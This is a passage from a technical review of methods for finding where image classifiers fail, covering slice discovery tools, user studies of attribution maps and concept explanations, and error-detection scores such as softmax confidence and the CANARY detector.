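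*CB-SLICE* groups only misclassified images. One of its benchmarks, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds and treats land birds on water as a known error slice. CB-SLICE returned groups of misclassified birds from this slice, but "land birds on water" would have been too broad a diagnosis, because the classifier got about 80% of those birds right. In one group, the errors seemed to involve the bird's size as well as the lake behind it, since nearly all birds labelled "medium size" in this dataset are water birds.

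### Manifold compactness

The main benchmark for slice discovery comes from Eyuboglu and colleagues, who created 1,235 test cases from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice by making a group rare in the training data, linking it with another label, or giving some of its examples wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But on slices made by linking a group with another label, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method that sorts the test images by correct and predicted label, for example putting all cows classified as boats together.

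Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, improved on Domino with a method called MCSD. They connect each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding and define a group's manifold compactness as its average number of connections per image. A group of 100 images with 800 connections among them scores 8. Their program gives each image a weight w(i) between 0 and 1 and maximises

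Σ w(i) × loss(i) + λ Σ w(i) × w(j) × q(i, j)

where q(i, j) is 1 if image j is one of the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. The first term favours errors, the second favours images that are close together, and λ sets the balance.

The table gives the share of each method's top ten images that came from the planted slice, averaged over the 886 publicly available test cases.

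| Method | Planted link | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot came last here, although it had the highest discovery rate on both SpotCheck and COCO. The measure used here considers only ten images and ignores how much of the slice a method covers, and the planted slices also differ in kind. In both comparisons the researchers' own method won, which is another reason not to trust the ranking too much.

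Yu and colleagues also looked for failures in classifiers with no planted fault. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 recognised 76% of people with blond hair but only 34% of those in MCSD's group, and every photograph in a random sample from the group showed a man. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, its accuracy was 91% overall and 63% in MCSD's group, where the sampled images were all taken from the left side. The images with the highest loss showed no such clear pattern in either case.

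These are plausible natural failures, but the low accuracies apply to the images that MCSD selected, not to all blond men or all side views. CelebA labels gender, so a developer could have compared the accuracy for blond men and women without a search. The approach is more useful for patterns that have no label. For example, among people without blond hair, MCSD found a group of women in vintage-looking photographs, and accuracy on this group was 76% instead of 98%.

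### Concept bottlenecks and medical records

CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a category. It changes each concept in turn to find the ones that most affect the answers on misclassified images, then groups those images by their concept predictions. A group's description can therefore name a wrongly predicted concept that led to the errors, whereas Domino's phrases come from CLIP and may be unrelated to the classifier.

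The table shows the share of the top ten images that belong to the benchmark's known slices, where 1 is perfect. MetaShift contains natural photographs of cats and dogs with an uneven mix of indoor and outdoor settings. In MNIST-Sum, a network adds two handwritten digits. The researchers added red to most examples of one digit pair and made another pair rare.

| Benchmark | Known slices | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
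|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Planted, in composite pictures | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | Predefined from labels | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| MetaShift | Predefined from labels | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum | Planted | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had an important advantage in finding the known slices, because its concepts already included the attributes that define them, such as the background, blond hair and the colour red. The method also found groups that matched no known slice, such as sums in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2. These would be the most valuable discoveries, but the researchers judged them only by looking at examples.

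*DEXTER* (2025) does not need such a list. It searches for words that strongly activate a category in the classifier, then uses CLIP to find the dataset images that match them. It identified the worst slice better than earlier methods did on CelebA and about as well on Waterbirds, but these slices were also known in advance.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to medical images by adding the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each X-ray. They planted three faults in chest X-ray classifiers and made the affected group 20% of every test set. Unusually, they also included a baseline without grouping, which was the share of all misclassified X-rays that had the attribute behind the fault.

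| Information used | Planted link | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Technical data | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Grouping helped most with the rare group, side views. The score of 0.91 for technical data is unsurprising, because those data record the view directly. For wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than treating all the errors as one group. The comparison also favours slice discovery, because Liu and colleagues scored the best of up to five groups, and an auditor could not tell which group was best without knowing the fault.

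Benchmarks are starting to include natural failures as well. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises the reliance on artificial spurious correlations and introduces a collection of error slices that experts identified among the real failures of several object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks the outlines of objects. With a similar collection for image classifiers, researchers could measure how many known natural slices a method finds. They still could not establish the false discovery rate, because a group missing from the experts' list could be a real failure the experts overlooked.

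## Studies of people diagnosing real errors

Benchmarks for slice discovery mostly compare a program's groups of images with groups known in advance. In practice, somebody has to look at a group and say what its images have in common, and that person can be wrong. Several researchers have therefore tested people, using two different tasks. One is to judge a single prediction, such as "boat" for a photograph of a cow. Anyone who can recognise a cow can reject that answer without learning anything about the classifier. The other task is to learn something about the classifier that also holds for new photographs, such as that it misses cows on beaches.

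### Fifteen students and sixty groups of photographs

Johnson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can learn where a model fails. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs without deliberately damaging it, so its errors occurred naturally. They studied photographs in which the network failed to report one of five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. They also made four groups of randomly drawn misclassified photographs, to imitate a developer looking through the errors on a held-out test set. This gave them 60 groups in total.

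The participants were 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each described 12 groups, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced which group. Each group was described by three participants, for 180 descriptions in total.

For each group, a participant saw 20 photographs with red borders around the errors. For comparison, the participant also saw 40 random photographs of the same kind of object and the network's overall accuracy on that kind of object. The participant wrote one description of the kind of photograph the network does badly on, marked the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard it was to write.

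The researchers tested each description as a hypothesis about the network. They used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description, went through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They chose these without knowing which method had produced the description or how often the network was wrong. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 of the 180. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 photographs that CLIP had picked using only the object's name.

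The comparison set matters because CLIP tends to pick clear views. The network found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's 100 photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

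Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that grouping natural errors helps people understand them better than browsing does. But even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong one would collect new photographs to fix a weakness that does not exist.

The result also gives little support for looking inside the network. PlaneSpot groups photographs by the network's activations, whereas Domino uses CLIP's embedding and needs only the network's answers. Domino did better, though its lead over PlaneSpot could be due to chance.

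### Coherent slices and wrong conclusions

Researchers often judge a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. Johnson and colleagues found that coherence was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Hypotheses from Domino or PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods.

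The likely reason is the same as in the example of the misclassified zebras. Both programs favour images the network got wrong, so a slice can consist of similar-looking errors from one group even when the network does no worse on that group than elsewhere. Coherence measures how well the words fit the slice and doesn't account for the photographs left out of it.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats this warning and presents a program that tries to find every example in a text dataset that fits a given description, so that developers can check their hypotheses. But coherence is still a popular measure of success. *CB-SLICE* favors measuring how uniform a slice is over measuring how much of a known slice it covers, because small, uniform slices are easier to act on. However, a perfectly uniform slice can still contain only examples the model got wrong.

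The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each slice from Domino or PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices, including one of "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, and the annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent. Different descriptions can all be correct if a slice mixes several weaknesses, but a developer who asks two colleagues to interpret a slice will often get different answers.

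### How firm the percentages are

Fifteen students are a small sample, and everyday photographs are easy to describe. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice properties that a student would miss, or disagree with colleagues even more. The number of hypotheses also makes the study look larger than it is, since there were only 20 slices per method. Each student wrote 12 hypotheses and three students described each slice, but the statistical test treated all the hypotheses as independent.

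Dropping hypotheses with too few matching photographs affected the methods unequally. An appendix lists 51 checked hypotheses for random errors, 44 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino, two more in total than the main text reports. By this count, Domino lost 17 of its 60 hypotheses and random errors lost nine. If all the dropped hypotheses were wrong, about 52% of Domino's hypotheses and 30% of those from random errors would be correct. If the nine from random errors were correct and Domino's 17 were wrong, Domino would keep only a small lead, 52% against 45%. The dropped hypotheses may also include those about the rarest groups, which are the hardest to find by ordinary testing.

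The 20-point threshold is arbitrary but makes little difference to the ranking. Domino was significantly better than random errors at every threshold from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot was significantly better only at 30. The small number of photographs behind each verdict is a more serious problem, because chance must have decided some of the verdicts. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±25 points with 15 photographs and about ±15 with 40.

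The percentages also depended heavily on the choice of photographs. When Johnson and colleagues compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object, the shares of correct hypotheses fell to 20% for random errors, 41% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino. When they also changed how CLIP searched for matches, the shares rose to 48%, 67% and 89%. The methods ranked in the same order both times, so the order is more reliable than any of the percentages.

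These variations do not remove one possible bias in Domino's favour. The matching photographs came from the same test images as the slices, and CLIP was used both to form Domino's slices and to search for the matches. Some errors from a Domino slice could therefore have turned up again when its description was checked.

A comparison group of students who guessed the network's weaknesses without seeing any errors would also have been useful. Most people with some training in computer vision would expect a network to miss small or partly hidden objects. In the *HiBug2* experiment on bears, a language model predicted difficult slices without any information about the classifier. Some of the correct hypotheses, including those based on random errors, may therefore have come more from general knowledge than from the photographs.

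Several students wanted to see more photographs so that they could test their ideas. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool that allows this. In one session, an expert suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow, typed a query, and used a slider to decide how many cases to include. The resulting group had five false alarms and eight missed cars, and the reported precision and recall imply about three correct detections. The tool makes it much quicker to follow up a suspicion, but about 16 cases are few and the expert chose how many to include, so a poor result is not yet proof of a general weakness.

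### Predicting what a classifier will answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested what 1,150 people recruited online had learned about a classifier by asking them to predict its answers. In each of three sessions, each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most conditions, attribution maps. The participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, without maps so that they could not infer the answers from them.

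The usefulness of a method is its utility:

utility = share of answers predicted correctly after training with maps / share predicted correctly after training without maps

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. A control group saw maps that mark eye-catching areas and don't depend on the classifier.

The researchers used three pairs of categories. They had trained one network on a biased set of huskies and wolves, so that it relied on the background. A second network told apart two families of leaves that most people cannot distinguish. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, which often confuses ImageNet's kit fox and red fox categories. For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, half of the networks' answers were wrong, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict those answers.

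| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the bias was planted. People correctly predicted about 82% of the classifier's answers with Grad-CAM, compared with 62% without maps. No method significantly improved their predictions for the foxes, where the errors were natural.

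Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Highlighting is enough when a network relies on snow, but when it relies on a fox's ears, the map highlights the ears of both species and the user still does not know which shape counts as a kit fox. They found that the more alike the highlighted areas of the two categories looked, the less useful the maps were, which supports this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three pairs of categories, which differ in many other ways.

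The evidence on natural errors comes from a single pair of foxes, so maps might still help with other errors, especially where a network relies on the background. The researchers also chose this pair because the network confuses the two, so participants did not have to discover the confusion themselves.

### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 participants to decide whether a ResNet-34 had classified individual photographs correctly. All participants saw each photograph with the network's answer and confidence, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw attribution maps from Grad-CAM, and a third saw attribution maps from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the answer. A fourth group saw a map of the most prominent object, made without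 using the classifier. The fifth saw the three training photographs of the predicted category that the network represented most similarly to the test photograph.

The photographs came from two sets, ImageNet as a whole and its 120 dog breeds. For each set, the researchers selected 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it misclassified, and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to cause an error. The table gives the share of correct judgements on the unaltered photographs.

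| Shown in addition to the answer and its confidence | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
| Extremal perturbation | 87% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Most prominent object | 84% | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 89% | 63% | 80% | 33% |

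Neither attribution map helped people catch natural errors. On ImageNet, people caught 2.5 percentage points more of the errors when shown the nearest training photographs, but with about 300 judgements per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. On dogs, the maps and the nearest photographs all made people more likely to accept wrong answers. This makes sense for the nearest photographs, since most people would see three dogs of a very similar breed as confirmation.

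On adversarial ImageNet images, people who saw the nearest training photographs judged 75% of the images correctly, about 4 percentage points more than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. If an altered picture of a bird gets the label of a quite different bird, the training photographs make the mistake obvious. On adversarial dog images, people did best with confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on a mix of natural and adversarial ImageNet images. The six who saw the nearest photographs judged 77% correctly and the five who saw Grad-CAM judged 68% correctly, but these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

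The maps appear to do much better when the results are weighted to match the natural mix of ImageNet images, but so does a map of the most prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier. The researchers reweighted the results because the test contained far more errors and difficult cases than ordinary use would. A program that accepted every answer above a confidence threshold would be right 81% of the time. People who saw only the answer and its confidence reached 85%, and those with maps, including the map of the most prominent object, reached about 87% to 89%.

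Grad-CAM raises the overall score mainly by leading people to accept more of the network's right answers. About three quarters of the images in the natural mix are easy, meaning that the network's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. When the network was right on these images, people with Grad-CAM accepted its answer 98% of the time, compared with 92% for people without a map. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer 78% of the time, compared with 79% without a map. A method can therefore raise the overall score without helping people catch the network's errors.

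Errors made with at least 80% confidence are especially important because a confidence threshold would not filter them out. On ImageNet, none of the five groups rejected more than 45% of them. Accepting some of them may have been reasonable, since many apparent errors have wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues examined medium-difficulty images that people shown the nearest photographs had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable labels.

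### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger set of experiments, which tested four kinds of explanation with 950 people. One was Grad-CAM, and the other three came from classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare its parts with typical patches from training photographs. The researchers hid the category names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

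People shown one prediction with its explanation tended to believe it. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they judged 72% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%. With the other three methods, people believed 54% to 63% of the incorrect predictions on birds.

Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it had no group without explanations. People may simply expect a classifier to be right most of the time. The study by Nguyen and colleagues is more informative because it measured acceptance both with and without explanations. On ImageNet, people accepted 62% of the answers without an explanation and 64% with Grad-CAM. On dogs, acceptance rose from 67% to 69% with Grad-CAM and to 73% with extremal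 perturbation or nearest photographs. Explanations can therefore increase trust, but people accepted most answers even without them.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible categories and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they were right 71% of the time when the network had classified the image correctly, but only 26% of the time when it had not. The maps evidently give some indication of the network's answer, but they did not help people find the correct category when that answer was wrong.

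This is a stricter test than most real uses, where people see category names and may know the objects. But when the researchers revealed the correct label for ImageNet pictures, performance fell slightly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises other parts of the design, arguing that people cannot reliably rate vague qualities on a fine scale and that the tasks present prototypes differently from the way the classifiers use them. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but not those for Grad-CAM.

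People still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and 11 for high-risk ones. An explanation's popularity with users is therefore poor evidence that it helps them find errors.

### Automatic scores and usefulness to people

Testing people is slow, so researchers want an automatic score that predicts which explanations will help. The common scores do this poorly. Nguyen and colleagues tried three measures of whether an explanation map falls on the object. The measures' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. The researchers calculated these correlations only for photographs that the network classified correctly, so the scores' value for finding errors is untested.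 Kim, Meister and colleagues also found almost no relationship between similar measures and people's confidence in a prediction.

Colin and colleagues found that a deletion score, which measures faithfulness rather than whether a map falls on the object, did not predict utility either. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. The study compared few methods, and deletion scores have problems of their own, so this result does not show that faithfulness is harmful. But a developer cannot choose a method for finding failures by its deletion score.

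### Noticing a faulty concept

Fel (2024) concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps are enough to identify simple biases but are of little use in complex cases. Fel, one of the researchers behind the prediction experiments, therefore turned to concepts, which are meant to show what a network has recognised as well as where. This helps only if people notice when the network uses a concept it should not.

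Many studies of concepts don't test whether people can use them to diagnose real errors. *ConEx* (2026), for example, describes a study in which 58 people matched a highlighted concept in a picture with one of five sets of examples and said whether the concepts were recognisable. Someone can recognise snow without realising that a wolf classifier should not depend on it.

In two experiments on railway safety, the psychologist Romy Müller tested how people judge an AI's faulty concepts. In both, a simulated AI decided whether a person pictured near railway tracks was in danger, and five other pictures showed what it had supposedly recognised. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

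*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested 33 people. The average rating was 63 when the pictures matched both the person's action and position relative to the tracks. It fell to 40 when the position varied and to 32 when the pictures shared only a superficial feature, such as red clothing. People therefore notice when an AI seems to ignore something important. But they gave almost the same rating whether the pictures showed various actions (55) or all showed the same wrong action (57), even though repeating the same wrong action suggests a systematic mistake.

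The second experiment in *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested 59 people on a feature that should not matter, the background. If all five pictures have the same background as the original, the AI may be relying on it, like a classifier that recognises cows by grass. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar concept pictures cast doubt on whether the AI will cope with other images. The average rating was nevertheless 55 with a repeated background and 54 with a varied one. Forty participants were indifferent, 14 preferred the repeated background, and only five preferred variation. When the distance to the tracks varied, people rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

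Together, the two experiments suggest that people penalise an AI for missing relevant features but not for including irrelevant ones. That would make spurious cues much harder to find, because a classifier that uses both the cow and the grass would look fine. However, the participants were not experts, the AI was not real, and a general rating is an indirect measure. Some people may have noticed the repetition but decided that it did not affect the AI's performance on that picture.

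People may do better when they are asked directly to look for spurious concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which the instructions explain the problem with an example of wolves and snow, and participants then mark the concepts that seem irrelevant. For one of the two classifiers, the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. This task is closer to real debugging than a general rating is, but a concept that looks irrelevant may not cause errors, so a developer would still have to check its effect on photographs.

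Concepts can also help people judge single predictions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Each person either judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, or identified the species of sparrows in photographs. Some had no help, some saw a model's answer, some also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer change. The model was wrong on two of the ten items.

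On the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with only the model's answer, and 83% with the concepts as well, whether or not they could change them. The concepts helped most when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is one of the few results in which an explanation clearly helped people resist a model's mistakes, though the difference was only just statistically significant and this task used text rather than images.

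Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that showing people concepts helps more than showing the answer alone only when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively change them. The sparrow task meets these conditions better than the email task, because most people do not know the two species but can see whether a bird has a striped chest. Participants chose whether to change any concepts, so part of the benefit may be due to more careful people being more likely to change them.

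A smaller study of factory products, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), counts an explanation as misleading if a person finds it helpful but judges the prediction wrongly. Among 32 participants, this happened in 3.1% of responses for the proposed method. This is worth measuring because an explanation that feels helpful can do more harm than one that people ignore. But the participants could also see the product, so the explanation may have contributed little to their correct judgements.

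Correcting "striped chest" for one sparrow changes the model's answer for that bird but leaves the model itself unchanged. A user who made the same correction for many birds might realise that the model often misses striped chests. The sparrow experiment did not test this, because each person was scored on ten separate birds and was never asked what kind of bird the model gets wrong.

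## Benchmarks for flagging individual misclassified images

A system can catch misclassified photographs using only a failure score for each image, without anyone learning what kinds of photographs its classifier gets wrong. The simplest score is low softmax confidence, so a method that uses the network's internal activity has to catch errors that confidence misses to improve on it.

### Ranking six photographs

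Suppose a classifier labels six photographs and gets two wrong. The table lists all six in order of the classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest. Photograph 3 is the cow on the beach that the classifier labeled a boat.

| Photograph | Confidence | Answer | Error rate among this photograph and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Right | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 2 | 95% | Right | 0 of 2 (0%) |
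| 3 | 84% | Wrong | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 4 | 80% | Right | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 5 | 70% | Right | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 55% | Wrong | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Calculating the AUROC means comparing each wrong answer with each right one, which makes eight pairs. The classifier was less confident about photograph 6 than about any of the four right answers, so low confidence ranks those four pairs correctly. It was less confident about photograph 3 than about photographs 1 and 2, but more confident about it than about photographs 4 and 5, which adds two correct pairs. Six of the eight pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75.

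Unlike the AUROC, a risk-coverage curve reflects how many errors the classifier makes. Coverage is the share of images for which the system accepts the classifier's answer, and risk is the error rate among those images. The last column of the table shows the risk as coverage rises from one photograph to all six. The average of these six values, 0.19, is the area under the curve (AURC). Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking, with both errors at the bottom, would give 0.09. Researchers often report the difference, here 0.10, as the excess AURC to judge the ranking separately from the classifier's accuracy.

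Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If photograph 3 moved to the top of the list, the AURC would jump from 0.19 to 0.44. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images, not just the accepted ones, and the same move would raise it only from 0.14 to 0.19. When they compared 13 failure scores on six datasets, switching measures substantially changed the ranking on five. A small lead on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a score is better.

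### Fifty errors in a thousand images

A detector that ranks images well can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 images, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the right ones unflagged (its specificity). The detector flags 40 of the 50 errors, but also 190 of the 950 right answers, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17%, are correct.

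The detector is still useful. A person who checks the flagged images finds an error in about one in six, compared with one in 20 in a random sample. Among the 770 answers that the system accepts, the error rate falls from 5% to 1.3%. If the classifier instead made 500 errors in 1,000 images, the same detector would flag 500 images, 400 of them correctly. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would be the same in both cases, so a hospital cannot predict the number of false alarms from these measures alone.

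### Why softmax confidence is hard to beat

Flagging images with low softmax confidence requires no further computation, so a more complicated score is worth using only if it detects errors better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from separate lines of research on ordinary test images, new subtypes of known categories, corrupted images, and images from categories absent from the training data. No specialised method beat the softmax baselines overall. The exception was the images from absent categories, which the classifier cannot label correctly.

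They also found that rounding can make the baseline look worse than it is. A computer may round very high confidence values to exactly 1, which creates ties between predictions that the classifier had ranked.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and also found that none consistently outperformed softmax confidence.

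However, the quality of the baseline depends on the classifier. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach even 95% accuracy on its most confident predictions, no matter how few of them were counted. Choosing another classifier can therefore improve error detection without a new failure score.

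An alternative to confidence is checking whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the picture, such as a slight rotation or blur. Kalita and Singh (2026) explain in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* why this adds so little. A change can alter the answer only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two. For the cow in the meadow, with logits of 5, 2 and 0, the gap is 3, so the logits have to move by at least 3/√2, or about 2.1. The classifier's output already includes the size of the gap, so the check adds information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap. They hardly did, since the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

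In 201 evaluations on unaltered images, this consistency score did worse than confidence for every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The score was more useful when an attacker had distorted the confidence. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which means attacked images usually received higher confidence than clean ones.

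Using a network's internal features does not guarantee better error detection either. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923. The distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted category had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining confidence, distance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the softmax values are spread) gave an AUROC of only 0.881.

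This is surprising because the fitting program could have given the distance no weight. But its data contained only 76 errors, and it was designed to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank images. Gogulapati also used 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. With these thresholds, the combination accepted 80.6% of the test images, fewer than the 84.8% that entropy alone accepted. The experiment covers one network, trained once.

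### The canary detector

Shin and Kim had more success with the internal features in their October 2026 study, which warned about automatically accepting confident answers. They argue that confidence is a single number, so very different sets of features can produce the same value. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features in its last layer, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave the confidence almost unchanged. An error might be visible in those directions.

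Their detector, CANARY, works as follows:

1. It takes the last-layer features of the training images that the classifier gets right and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. It removes these directions, which mostly separate the categories, and keeps the rest of the features, called the residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the hundredth-nearest one among the correctly classified training images of the predicted category.
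3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
4. It combines the two percentiles into one score:

S = w × ln s(m) + (1 − w) × ln s(r)

Here s(m) is the confidence percentile, s(r) is the residual percentile, and w is a weight chosen on validation images. A low S suggests an error. The weight was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five main classifiers, so confidence dominates the score. For example, with w at 0.95, an image with median confidence and a residual more unusual than those of 99% of the reference images gets about the same score as an image with a median residual and confidence at the 41st percentile.

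Removing the 512 main directions matters because the confidence already contains much of the information in the features. For example, comparing an image with its predicted category instead of all categories raised the residual's own AUROC by 5.6 points, but this gain fell to about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined the residual with confidence.

The detector was tested on five classifiers under 77 conditions each. Its AUROC was at least as high as that of confidence alone in 379 of the 385 comparisons, and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. The average gain for a classifier was small, between 0.001 and 0.009. The gain was largest for classifiers whose confidence ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images, so a developer can estimate the likely benefit in advance.

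CANARY also had the best average AUROC among 20 detectors on four of the five classifiers, with a near-tie on the fifth. Many other detectors that also use internal features did much worse than confidence. On ViT-B/16, a nearest-neighbour distance in the full feature space had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

These results are weaker evidence about natural failures than the number of comparisons suggests. Of the 385 comparisons, 375 used artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, five used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and five used ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim separately tested the classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of 16,825 photographs of objects in varied settings, where the gain was between zero and 0.017.

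### Why confidence does so badly on ImageNet-A

The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for each of the five classifiers. The range for corrupted images covers the averages for noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The last column gives CANARY's result on ImageNet-A.

| Classifier | Ordinary validation images | Corrupted images | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A, CANARY |
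|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For ResNet-50, confidence is a good guide to errors on corrupted images but hardly better than guessing on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs. ObjectNet also consists of unaltered photographs, and the AUROC there is about 0.8 for every classifier. This is strong evidence that confidence can detect natural errors.

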